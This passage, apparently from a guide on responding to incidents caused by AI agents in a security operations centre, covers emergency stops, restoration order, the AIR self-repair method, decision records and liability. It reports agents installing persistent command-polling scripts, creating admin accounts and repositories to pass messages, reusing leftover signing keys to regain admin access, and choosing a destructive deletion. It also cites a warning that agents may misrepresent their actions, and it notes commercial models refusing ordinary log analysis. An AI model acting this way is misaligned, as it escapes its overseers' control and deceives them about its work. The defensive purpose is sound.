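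Stopping the model only prevents it from choosing new actions. At Hugging Face, an agent installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds, and such a script can keep running after the agent stops. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different model had found signing keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to become administrators again.

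The finance agent cannot create accounts or install scripts, but some of its actions would still continue. The analyst could stop them in this order:

1. Pause the workflow, including runs that are waiting for an approval. Otherwise the ten-minute countdown may end and disable another account.
2. Revoke the response agent's tokens and disable its identity. Some systems accept a token until it expires, so the analyst should check that a new command fails.
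3. Cancel commands waiting in other systems, such as Defender's repeated attempts to isolate a laptop that is switched off.
4. Remove the VPN's address from the watch list, after saving a copy, so that the SIEM stops raising alerts about it.
5. Save the logs, the case files and the exact version of the workflow before anyone repairs or restarts it.

An emergency stop can also block a repair. If the step that releases isolated laptops after an hour belongs to the workflow, pausing the workflow leaves them isolated. The release should run as a separate job, with its own identity, that the emergency stop doesn't affect.

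### Restoring service while an attack may continue

The first verdict, about Hansen, was wrong, but some of the later ones may have been right, so a team should not undo everything at once, even under pressure. An attacker might have taken over one of the five other accounts, or provoked the cascade to hide an attack. Before restoring an account, an analyst should check the original sign-in records and phone the employee. The agents' findings should not count as evidence, because they may all repeat the same mistake.

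The analyst should restore accounts and machines in order of dependency. Hansen can release the payroll at 17:00 only if the payroll file exists. The job that creates the file needs the fifth colleague's account, so the analyst checks and re-enables that account first, then runs the job and confirms that the file is complete. The four laptops can wait unless someone needs one of them for the payroll. If the analyst still has doubts about the account after the phone call, the company could run the job under a new account with only the access the job needs.

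People disagree about what counts as a good recovery. Participants in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people rated the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A payroll manager and a security analyst might disagree even more, so they should agree on the order of restoration before an incident.

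The team may also need a language model to help investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models the company tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A SOC should test its chosen model on such logs in advance.

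### AIR: agents that respond to their own incidents

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates part of this procedure. A developer writes rules in plain language, each of which names the tool that triggers it, describes the harm to look for and specifies the repair. For example, after the agent runs code, a rule might have it check whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder and, if so, delete the copy. After the repair, the agent abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

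Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or use a web browser, all running on GPT-5. AIR detected 729 of the 757 incidents (96%). It repaired more than 90% of the repairable incidents for each kind of agent. However, 445 of the coding agent's 567 incidents (78%) belonged to categories that the researchers treated as irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online. For these, AIR could only try to prevent similar incidents in the future.

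AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, though with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. The checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer. Rules written by a language model worked less well than the developers' rules, and some required impossible steps, such as restoring a file that no longer existed.

Using AIR unchanged in a SOC would create three problems. The agent judges its own actions, so if a false explanation persuaded it to isolate a laptop, it would probably also conclude that the isolation was justified. AIR checks for harm after each step, but the harm from isolating Hansen's laptop appears only when she misses the payroll deadline. And if the agent abandons its task after a repair, nobody is handling the alert, so the workflow should pass the alert to an analyst.

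A person also needs to review the new rules. After one wrong isolation, an agent might write a rule against isolating any laptop that has used a VPN. An attacker could provoke the wrong isolation to get that rule written, then use a VPN for the real attack. The AIR approach is most useful for simple checks with a known remedy, such as releasing a laptop that the workflow isolated without a matching case.

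### The record of a decision

To find out why the workflow disabled an account, an investigator has to see what the agent saw at the time. Running the case again is not enough, because the model may give a different answer and the SIEM may have received new records. For each action, the platform could save a record like this:

```
case             4475, from watch-list alert 90217
workflow         version 38, last changed by its author on 12 Nov
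model, prompt    exact model version, prompt version 9
evidence shown   signin-88240 (hash and link to the original)
evidence missing approval records from the employee's phone
agent's output   full text, saved unchanged
command          disable_account, second colleague
policy check     passed, rules version 12
approval         none: veto open 14:30 to 14:40, message not opened
identity         response agent, token 5521
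state before     account active
result           account disabled at 14:40:02
caused by        case 4471, watch-list entry 310
```

The last line links the cases, so an investigator can trace the five disabled accounts back to the wrong verdict about Hansen. Without it, the log would contain five separate cases that each look reasonable. The approval line shows that nobody read the message, which is different from someone reading it and choosing not to object.

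The record should include the agent's written reasoning, but this reasoning does not prove what caused the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions. Investigators should compare the reasoning with the evidence shown and with the target system's log.

### Who answers for the harm

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro incident and the newspaper's could both be true. A misconfigured role may have made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen to do it. Calling the incident "user error" identifies a permission to fix but doesn't explain why the agent used that permission for the deletion. If people blame the agent instead, nobody is responsible for fixing the permission.

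A company can assign these duties before an incident. In the finance workflow they might look like this:

| Role | Answers for | What to establish after the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow author | The blocks, routes and limits | Why an unconfirmed finding could reach the watch list |
| Approver | Decisions made on the evidence shown | Whether anyone read the veto messages, and what they contained |
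| Operator, the company that runs the SOC | Permissions, staffing and the emergency stop | Who accepted that silence would count as consent, with no cap on disabled accounts |
| Vendor | Whether the product works as documented | Whether the platform enforced its limits and recorded every action |

An approver who saw only the agent's summary should not take the blame for evidence it left out. If nobody answered the approval request, responsibility falls on whoever decided that the action could go ahead anyway. The vendor would bear more responsibility if the platform had failed to enforce a limit, as in the Kibana flaws.

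Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for a law journal's blog, argues that the emerging liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent, while many systems pass work between agents from different companies. If the triage agent came from one vendor and the response agent from another, each vendor could blame the other's output. A SOC can reduce this risk by contractually requiring each vendor to keep the records described above and hand them over within a fixed time after an incident.
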